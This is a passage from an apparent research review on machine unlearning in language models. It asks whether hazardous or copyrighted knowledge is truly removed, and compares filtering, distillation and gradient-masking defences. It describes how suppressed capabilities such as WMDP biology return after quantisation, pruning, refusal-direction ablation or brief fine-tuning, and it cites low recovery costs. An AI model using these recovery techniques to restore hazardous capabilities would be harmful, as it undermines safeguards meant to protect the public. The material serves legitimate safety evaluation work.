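| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two models unlearned with a retention penalty seem to retain no more of the novels than the retrained model. At 4 bits, they reproduce the novels almost as well as the original model does at 4 bits. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, and it did not help the retrained model, so the text must still have been in the unlearned models' weights. This is cleaner evidence of suppression than relearning provides, because rounding involves no further training. Across the methods with a retention term, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Models unlearned with gradient ascent alone kept none of it at either precision, but they also scored zero on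 the retain set.

The effect follows from how rounding works. A simple form of quantisation divides the range of the weights into equal steps and moves each weight to the nearest one:

Δ = (largest absolute weight) ÷ 2^(N−1)

quantised weight = Δ × round(weight ÷ Δ)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose that the largest weight is 200. With 4 bits, Δ is 25. A weight of 40 becomes 50, and if unlearning has moved it to 43, it still becomes 50, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56. The two weights become about 40.6 and 43.8, and most of the change survives. At 4 bits, a change of 3 affects the rounded value only if it happens to cross a boundary between steps, which it would do about 12% of the time.

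Unlearning methods usually keep changes to a model's weights deliberately small. Zhang and colleagues list peak learning rates of no more than 0.00001 in three common benchmarks, a thirtieth of the rate used to pretrain Llama 3 8B, and retention terms further limit how much the weights change. When they raised the learning rate and changed only the most relevant parts of the network, forgetting survived 4-bit rounding much better, but one of the resulting models lost almost all its accuracy on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge. This conflict is hard to avoid with these methods, because keeping the changes small protects a model's useful skills but also lets rounding erase the unlearning.

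Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. The informal replication tested both kinds of compression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using TOFU. The table shows the average probability the model gave to correct answers about the forgotten authors. This average was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in a model never trained on those authors.

| Method | After unlearning | 4-bit | Smallest 20% of weights deleted | Smallest 30% deleted |
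|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retention term | 0.028 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |

Deleting weights cannot teach a model about invented authors, so the knowledge that returned after pruning must still have been in the model. General performance held up after pruning, and it improved in models unlearned with gradient ascent. A developer who tested the model, compressed it for release and then checked only its general performance would have had no sign that the knowledge had returned.

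Gradient ascent had made many of its largest changes to weights that were already close to zero, which helps explain the result. In one type of weight matrix, 76% of the most-changed weights were among the smallest 10%. Pruning deleted those weights, and the changes with them. SimNPO's changes were two to four times as large as those of the other methods, which probably explains why more of its effect survived 4-bit rounding and light pruning.

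Xu and colleagues found that quantisation, adversarial prompts and worked examples all failed to restore knowledge once forgetting had become catastrophic, even in models that recovered it after relearning. A capability that does not return after quantisation may therefore still be suppressed rather than removed.

### Reading the hidden knowledge directly

Surviving knowledge is visible in the weights of the two-layer logic networks of Kodama and colleagues. The network had to recognise whether any clause in a formula was true, and a typical clause was "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on".

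Some neurons in the first layer detect particular clauses. A neuron that detects the example clause has large positive weights on inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15. Other neurons suppress false alarms. A clause therefore leaves a visible pattern in the weights, and the researchers compared this pattern before and after erasure using cosine distance, which is 0 if two patterns point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.

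Gradient ascent was tuned until the network never recognised the erased clause but still recognised the others. The distance between the old and new patterns was 0.000 in the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 in those that suppress false alarms, so the weights still encoded the erased clause. Task-vector subtraction left distances of 0.004 and 0.017. In distilled networks, which had learned only the other clauses, both distances were about 1, so no trace of the old pattern remained. These differences match the recovery times, which were longest for distillation.

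The readable weights also help to explain why training on the other clauses could bring back the erased one, as it did in 46% of runs after gradient ascent. One possibility was that erasure had been so slight that almost any disturbance would undo it. Another was that clauses share parts of the network, so that practising some of them pulls the shared parts back to their old values. To decide between these, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the movement during recovery lay along the line between the erased and the original weights:

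parallel fraction = (movement along that line) ÷ (total movement)

For a clause with four inputs, movement in a random direction would give an average of about 0.42. After training on unrelated clauses, the measured averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. Recovery retraced the path of erasure, which favours the second explanation. The result shows that this can happen, but the networks have only two layers and the task is pure logic, so it doesn't establish that the same thing happens in language models.

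The weights of large models are not readable, but their activations can give indirect evidence of what the models know. Peleg and colleagues compared a model's activations for questions about a subject with those for the same questions with the subject's identity removed. The differences tended to point in a similar direction if the model knew the subject and scattered if it did not. This separated Harry Potter from TOFU's fictitious authors in all ten models tested.

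After unlearning, models with more scattered differences were harder to restore by putting examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. This scatter had a different relationship with other attacks, so it is a useful warning sign but not a general test of removal.

### Knowledge that refusal does not hide

Refusal training suppresses answers, and unlearning often seems to do the same, so unlearning might only teach a model to refuse one more subject. If so, cancelling the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified should bring the knowledge back.

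A small 2026 experiment tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method on WMDP biology. Only one version, made with a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test. Cancelling its refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its biology score did not improve. The measurement was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The other five versions were too damaged, had already stopped refusing, or were ones in which the experimenter found no direction that fully controlled refusal.

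The RMU variant still had its knowledge of biology, although it scored only 34.3% where the original model had scored 73.2%. Cancelling a different direction, based on how unlearning had changed the model's activations on biology questions, raised the score to 57.9%. Fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contains no biology, also raised the score, from 28.1% to 69.5% in a model treated with standard RMU. In at least one case, then, unlearning had hidden knowledge by a mechanism separate from refusal, so an evaluator who removes a model's refusals and still gets a low score cannot conclude that the knowledge is gone.

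The same experiment shows how general damage to a model can be mistaken for forgetting, and repair of that damage for recovery of the forgotten knowledge. After gradient ascent with a retention term, one model scored 26.4% on biology and 24.9% on general knowledge, both about chance. Training on mathematics raised these scores to 54.1% and 54.7%, so the model had regained its general ability to answer questions. An NPO model kept a general-knowledge score of 54.6% but wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, which multiple-choice tests could not detect.

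Higher scores did not always mean usable knowledge either. The experimenter read a sample of the two RMU models' written answers to questions they got right only after the second direction was cancelled. The reasoning supported the chosen answer in 40% to 47% of the sample. For questions the same models had answered correctly all along, the figure was 60% to 63%, so some of the incoherence came from the original unlearning.

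## What fast relearning does and does not prove

Many of the results so far depend on the same inference: a model regained a capability quickly, so it must have had it all along. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model failed a test of the capability.
2. Brief fine-tuning restored the capability.
3. That fine-tuning could not have taught the capability from nothing.
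4. Therefore, the capability was already in the weights.

The third premise is the hardest to establish because fine-tuning is a form of teaching. The first two rest on measurements, but these can also mislead.

### Whether the model failed and then recovered

Failing a test is weak evidence if the test cannot distinguish models that learned the material from models that did not. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make image classifiers forget particular training photographs. When the photographs were typical of their class, a network trained without them still labelled them almost perfectly, so there was nothing to recover. The researchers therefore focused on unusual photographs, which a network usually labels correctly only if it has trained on them.

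Whether a model seems to recover can depend on the scoring method. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 open-ended WMDP questions from 1 to 10. In one set of runs, the average grade fell from 5.92 to 1 after unlearning with NPO, then rose to 5.08 after relearning. Part of that rise may be a return to coherent writing, because the grade reflected how relevant an answer was and unlearned models could write near-gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used RMU instead, they easily restored multiple-choice answers but could not get the model to complete sentences again.

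### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

One way to rule out teaching is to test the model on facts that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Zheng and colleagues did this with biographies of invented people. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed the idea into a general test of unlearning. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, split the facts at random into five parts, retrained the model on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions).

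The facts in the test have to be independent of each other. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980, so if relearning the first fact brings back the second, the second must have been in the model already. The test works because unlearning suppressed all the facts together, so reversing the suppression for some of them tends to reverse it for the rest.

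Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the model would have learned 1949 instead. After complete removal, nothing in the weights would differ predictably between the two cases.

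The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on facts it had learned in pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge and a filtered version of WMDP. They unlearned these facts with RMU, with gradient ascent plus a retention term, or by training on wrong answers. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

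with both accuracies measured on the fifth part. The rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. This slightly overstates the recovery, because even a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 53%. It would then have regained about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

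These experiments are from 2024, but more recent results support the same conclusion. In Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), RMU models regained almost all their lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger had no copy of Llama 3 that had never learned the pretrained facts, so they had to choose the questions carefully to argue that the facts were independent of one another. They could test independence directly on a set of random birthdays for invented people, split into five parts. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays was trained on four parts and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the fifth, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

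The researchers then deliberately hid knowledge of birthdays in a model. They taught it the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the upper half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%. A model never taught the birthdays reached only 31.2%, so the retraining had clearly uncovered existing knowledge rather than taught it.

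Unlearning birthdays in the ordinary way, without freezing any layers, gave a different result. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, those lower rates are about what a model that had never learned the birthdays would score.

An early version of the paper reported that these birthdays did come back. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Removing the duplicates eliminated most of the recovery after the other two methods. It is unclear why the duplicates had such a large effect, but the correction shows that this test can be very sensitive to small flaws in the data.

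An informal experiment with TOFU's invented authors compared unlearned models with a model that had never been taught about the forgotten authors. The experimenter retrained each model on a tenth of those authors and measured the average probability it gave to correct answers about the rest. This probability rose from 0.206 to 0.458 in a model unlearned with NPO and from 0.001 to 0.260 in one unlearned with RMU, but fell slightly, from 0.116 to 0.092, in the never-taught model. Both unlearned models had therefore kept something that the never-taught model lacked.

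### An exact baseline

Siddiqui and colleagues used image classifiers because these are small enough to retrain from scratch, which gives an exact baseline. It is also clear what a classifier should forget, whereas it is hard to separate the biology a language model should lose from the biology it should keep.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set contained 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. A network trained without them labelled slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level, so by this test alone they seemed to have worked.

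The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped from around 50% to nearly 100% in several unlearned networks, but stayed at around 50% in the network trained without them. Since the fine-tuning taught that network nothing about the pictures, the unlearned networks that recovered must have kept information from their original training.

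The effect was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on new pictures instead of the retain set. Training on the original data may move the weights back towards their old values, as training on the remaining clauses did in Kodama and colleagues' logic networks.

This is the cleanest evidence for the third premise, but it concerns small image classifiers and the labels of particular photographs. It shows that quick recovery can reveal hidden information, but not that it always does.

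### Relearning from harmless or unrelated text

If the retraining text does not contain the answers, the model is also less likely to have learned them from it. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then unlearned the excerpt. Fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters made the model reproduce much more of the original wording. Those facts do not reveal the novel's exact sentences, so the wording must already have been in the model.

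In a more controlled experiment, they trained a model on lists of common names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on various texts, none of which taught it that "Mark" follows "Anthony", and tested it on 100 prompts ending in "Anthony".

| Text used for relearning | Prompts on which the pair returned |
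|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |

Unrelated text thus helped a little, but related text helped far more. The original strength of the association also mattered. After 17 steps of relearning on text ending in "Anthony", the pair returned every time if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The last result suggests that the relearning text could not teach the pair by itself.

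Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning makes each word of a passage less likely without breaking the associations between words. If the model starts to produce the first part again, the rest can follow.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes the importance of a shared topic. It re-examines a later benchmark by Hu and colleagues in which text on the same topic restored the most knowledge. The sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training. When the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps and compared their best scores, related text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter part of the benchmark, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

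The filler result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score measured how much of an answer's wording matched the original model's answer. A model that returned to normal phrasing could score higher without recovering any facts.

The paper's experiments with invented authors are more convincing, because they required the model to give the author's exact full name. They also suggest why sentence structure matters. Unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Fine-tuning on the same phrases about other authors restored the phrases, which also brought back the unlearned names. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, it suppressed the names more directly, and after enough unlearning, fine-tuning did not restore them.

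In other cases, fine-tuning on unrelated text does not restore the suppressed capability. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny transformer to recite a secret sentence, then edited its weights to stop the recitation. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary background text never raised the probability of the secret above 0.0026.

These results may be compatible. Unrelated text could help restore knowledge when unlearning has disrupted something that many answers share, such as ordinary phrasing or a model's general ability to use its middle-layer activations. This would also explain why school mathematics restored biology scores after RMU. Unrelated text would be much less likely to reverse an edit that affects only one isolated sentence. No study has yet tested this explanation by applying both kinds of suppression to the same knowledge.

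*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusual example of how training can reveal knowledge the model already had. The researchers used a method related to RMU that pushes activations for hazardous text in a meaningful direction instead of a random one. They found one such direction by comparing a model's activations for bare country names with its activations for prompts asking for the country's capital.

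Unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity with this direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 27.4%. It also raised the model's accuracy at naming a capital when given only the country, from 24.6% to 69.0%. Unlearning with a random direction instead lowered the capitals accuracy to 11.2%. The original model could already name 91.5% of the capitals when the prompt asked for them, so the training had changed which prompts led it to use this knowledge.

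Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask the hazardous knowledge. Even if the model did not recover this knowledge after training on unrelated text, that would not show the method had erased any of it.

### Hard cases

A model can sometimes infer a forgotten fact from related facts it retains. If it has lost a scientist's year of birth but retains the fact that she died in 1950 at age 70, it can calculate the year. Fine-tuning might simply make it more likely to do the calculation. In one sense the information is in the weights, but the unlearning method has not necessarily failed, since a model trained without any direct statement of the birth year could do the same. Comparison with a never-taught baseline settles such cases if the baseline has the same related facts.

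The retraining data can also contain answers to the test questions. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier study retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, then tested it on some questions that those books answer. Some overlap is harder to spot. Deeb and Roger found pairs of WMDP questions that tested almost the same fact in different words, and groups of questions that required the same skill. Their filter kept only 785 of 3,260 questions, although most of the discarded questions probably would not have caused a problem.

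A model can also learn a skill quickly because of its general ability, even if it never had that skill before. Marosi and Antal's chess models that were never taught the skill did this, as did the control model in Jain and colleagues' story experiment. An evaluator who doesn't compare against such models could mistake fast learning for recovery of a suppressed skill.

Deeb and Roger's method is difficult to apply to skills. Practising some programming problems makes a model better at others, so there is no independent part of the skill to hold back. This matters for safety because some dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, depend on skills as well as facts. For skills, an evaluator has to use the recovery-cost ratio instead.

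Even a low ratio supports a weaker conclusion for skills than for facts. A model cannot guess a random birthday, so if it recovers one without seeing it again, it must have stored it. A skill has parts, and the weights may contain most of them without ever having contained the whole skill, as in Naidu and colleagues' networks before they could add. Brief training might then combine the parts for the first time.

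A single memorised secret is the hardest case to interpret. Rupa and Andy tested four edits to their tiny transformer. After each edit, they trained the model directly on the secret and counted the steps until the secret's probability passed 90%. This took one step after an edit to the attention values, two after an edit to the embeddings (which represent the input characters), and three after an edit to the feedforward block, either alone or together with the attention values. The unedited model took two steps.

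Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step had not been removed. This may be true, but the step counts do not establish it. The unedited model took two steps even though it had never lost the secret, which suggests that the measurement cannot distinguish such small differences. The training data also contained the secret itself, and they did not test a network trained on the same background text without the secret. If that network could also memorise one short sentence in two or three steps, fast relearning would be just as likely after removal as after suppression.

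### What probes add

A probe doesn't teach the model anything, because it reads the activations without changing the weights. But a successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the information, and the model itself may be unable to use it.

Rupa and Andy trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases it had not. They tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that compared two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In Pythia-70M, the difference reached 0.643 in one layer.

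Removing the probe's direction from the model's activations in that layer reduced the difference to 0.161, but the model could still recite the passages almost as well as before. The probe had therefore detected a sign of memorisation that recitation hardly depended on. Recognising that a passage is familiar is also much easier than reproducing it, so even a perfect probe of this kind would not recover the text.

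Conversely, a probe can still detect memorisation after the model has stopped reciting. Rupa and Andy trained a small network that had memorised several secrets to imitate one that had never memorised them. Its probability of producing the secrets fell to at most a few in 100,000, but a probe still identified memorised prompts with 92.2% accuracy, compared with at most 66.1% in the network being imitated. The probe result alone does not show that what remained would make relearning faster, though it did in Lee and colleagues' similar experiment with Korean.

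Probe results need a baseline as much as relearning results do. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which could not have memorised anything, had an average difference of 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 in the trained model. Much of the apparent memorisation therefore came from the network's design and the texts. The contrast between the two models was clearer in the last layer, where the difference was −0.042 with random weights and 0.241 after training.

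A low probe score can also mislead. In one of Rupa and Andy's experiments, training a model to defeat a probe reduced the probe's accuracy to zero, where guessing would have given 50%. A probe that is always wrong still separates the two groups perfectly, and reversing its answers makes it always right. Auditors can account for this by reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy.

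Probes can also miss knowledge that remains in the weights but does not reach the activations in a readable form. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy, even though retraining and adversarial prompts can recover the knowledge.

### When nothing comes back

A successful recovery can show that a capability survived, but a failed one shows only that a particular attempt did not work. An evaluator can try only some of the possible training data, settings and tests, so

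best recovery found ≤ best recovery possible

and the gap between the two is unknown.

The result can depend on the amount of training alone. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with names, the strongest pair returned on 8% of prompts after seven steps of relearning and on 100% after 17. But when they tried to recover the titles of invented authors' books, success declined after 40 steps, so an evaluator who checks only the end of a run can miss a capability that returned and was lost again.

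Whether a capability returns also depends on how recovery is attempted. Lowering numerical precision brought back unlearned text in Zhang and colleagues' language models. It did not bring back the forgotten photographs in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, but fine-tuning did. Deeb and Roger tested a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying more training settings than in their other experiments, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

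It is therefore unclear whether unlearning removed the birthdays that did not come back. It may have, perhaps because knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower than knowledge from pretraining and easier to erase. But if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some facts might not bring back the others, even though all of them are still in the model.

A failed attempt to recover knowledge is more informative if the same procedure works on a model known to contain hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model's lower layers, and their procedure recovered them even though they had also trained the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind. This makes it more plausible that the birthdays that did not return were removed, but they could still be hidden in a way that the procedure does not reverse.

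## Attempts to remove a capability for good

A failed attempt to recover a capability never proves that it was removed, so the most useful way to compare removal methods is by how much training it takes to undo them. The standard is a model that never learned the material, which has a recovery-cost ratio of 1. Anyone who holds the weights can still teach the missing subject to a model with that ratio, and for some subjects this takes little training.

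### Never teaching the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter had two stages. First, a keyword search looked for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 91% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set.

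Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance in that second format and showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences added after pretraining. One such defence, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Harmless retraining had restored the accuracy of Siddiqui and colleagues'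 classifiers on forgotten photographs, but the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to restore.

Filtered models could still answer hazardous biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for propensities. Another team trained models on data with toxic text filtered out, and these models were not consistently harder to turn harmful. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Training filtered models on false biology, to do more than keep them ignorant, brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores.

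### The same ignorance at different speeds

How many steps a model resists depends on more than what it knows. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show this with a network that has only two weights:

output = a × b × x

Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs abx, and the task is to output x, which is always 1 or −1. If a = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer, whether b is 0 or 1. But if b = 1, one gradient step of size 1 takes the network to a = 1 and b = 1, which solves the task, while if b = 0, the gradient is zero and the network never learns. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which requires that nothing in the weights depend on the forgotten answers, therefore can't guarantee slow learning.

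Similarly, rescaling some of a large network's weights can speed up or slow down gradient descent without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models by training them on some of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. On questions left out of the training, the strictly filtered model reached 45.3% without rescaling and 54.0% with it. The unfiltered model reached 60.0% without rescaling, but only 42.7% with a different rescaling that slowed its learning.

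In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights represent the model. In their discussion, they claim only that removing information cannot certify resistance by itself. This milder claim fits the evidence better, because the test used three runs per model and a small fraction of the original 10,000 steps, and the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points. Only the filtered model had been sped up in that comparison, so measuring what filtering contributes would require comparing the fastest version of each.

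### Recovery cost and model size

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo data filtering. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins and their close relatives in the training data. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on the withheld sequences until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size at predicting hidden amino acids.

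| Number of weights | Computation needed, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The dollar figures for the smaller models are based on the price that Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest model. All the figures are for a group of viral proteins on which capability was slow to recover.

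Part of the increase comes from larger models using more compute per token, but they also needed more data. They learned faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind unfiltered models of the same size, because larger models gain more from viral data. Every model still recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues note that an earlier study of GPT-2 models found a different trend in the share of pretraining tokens needed, so it is unclear how the compute needed for recovery would grow in much larger models.

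They trained only one model of each kind, and their costs exclude the work of finding suitable data, though most of the data for viral proteins is public. They estimate that reversing the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, again excluding the work of finding data.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering cannot help a model that has already been trained. Lee and colleagues found a partial substitute by building on their Korean experiment, in which the old weights gave the model a head start in relearning. If those weights are the problem, a developer can keep the unlearned model's behaviour and replace its weights.

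The method begins with ordinary unlearning. A new network with random weights, the student, then trains to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on unlabelled text. The student learns little about the capability because the unlearned model no longer displays it, and the structure that would have allowed fast relearning remains in the old weights. When Lee and colleagues tried to restore Korean, or multiplication and division, the students relearned far more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied. Some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

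The student inherits whatever ability the unlearned model still shows. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, while training the model towards uniform guesses left 1.3% and 80%. The student that copied the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

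new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0, the student starts from the unlearned model itself. With α and β both at 1, it starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. To compare the results, let F be a model's performance on the forbidden task after an attempt to restore it:

robustness = (F of unlearned model − F of student) ÷ (F of unlearned model − F of filtered model)

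A score of 0 means that distillation added nothing, and 1 means that the student is as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. More damage made the student more robust but took longer to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 already helped. For arithmetic, an α below about 0.55 helped little. At its strongest, the method matched data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

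The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Distillation made a two-billion-parameter Gemma model more resistant to relearning WMDP material, but its general-knowledge score fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the results were weaker because they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

One member of the team has since argued that robust unlearning may always require a lot of compute. The same weights support many abilities, so removing one means rebuilding much of what the others rely on. Heavy damage to the weights may therefore be necessary but not enough, and a developer would still have to check that the capability doesn't return when the model is retrained.

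### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

If knowledge is hard to remove because it is spread through the network, a developer can try to control where it is stored during pretraining. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to do this on small models. The method blocks or weakens the training signal from chosen examples in most of the network, so that they mainly change one designated part. Deleting that part after training should remove the knowledge.

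In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the extra neurons worked better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

The reason is an effect they call absorption. In a larger model, they routed the training signal for the word "California" to a single number in the network's activations. That number also became associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to train the same part. Filtering lacks this protection, because every document the filter misses trains the whole network.

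Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in each layer for the unwanted subject, and treats each piece of text according to its label:

| Label | While the model makes its prediction | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The whole network is active | Reserved weights only |
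| Other subjects | The reserved weights are set to zero | All the other weights |
| Uncertain | The whole network is active | All weights |

During training on other subjects, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets these weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to reach the baseline level on the subject.

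| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

With the model trained without biology articles as the baseline, the recovery-cost ratio is about 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for gradient masking. By this test, gradient masking was as effective as leaving biology out of training.

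Masking also struck a better balance between losing biology and keeping everything else than either filter did, though it used about 6% more computing power. Shilov and colleagues attribute the better balance to masking's tolerance of wrong labels, which are common in practice. They note that when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only about 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. In another experiment, less information from unlabelled text leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny, so the trend is only weak evidence about large ones.

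Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. However, the developer has to choose the unwanted subject before training begins.

### Defences added to a finished model

Many researchers have instead tried to change a finished model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails, which has proved much harder. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

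In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause in 15 defences. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to ruin its general abilities if someone tries to teach it such behaviour. Across the 15, they found four kinds of loss function. In the table, θ stands for the released weights, L_align for the ordinary loss on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, L_h for the loss on harmful answers, and L_c for the loss on general tasks.

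| Template | Loss to minimise | What the defence prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Any small change δ to the weights or activations |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Training that builds on the features present at release |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | A short simulated attack that turns θ into θ′ |
| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Harmful training that also damages general abilities |

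R_purge penalises useful structure in the activations for harmful text. In the look-ahead template, R penalises a model that has become harmful or remained useful after the simulated attack. L_couple links progress on harmful answers to failure on harmless ones.

Each of these losses models a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. There is no reason to expect a defence trained against a short simulated attack to withstand a long one. The defender has to choose the size of the simulated attack before release, and an attacker can then use a larger one.

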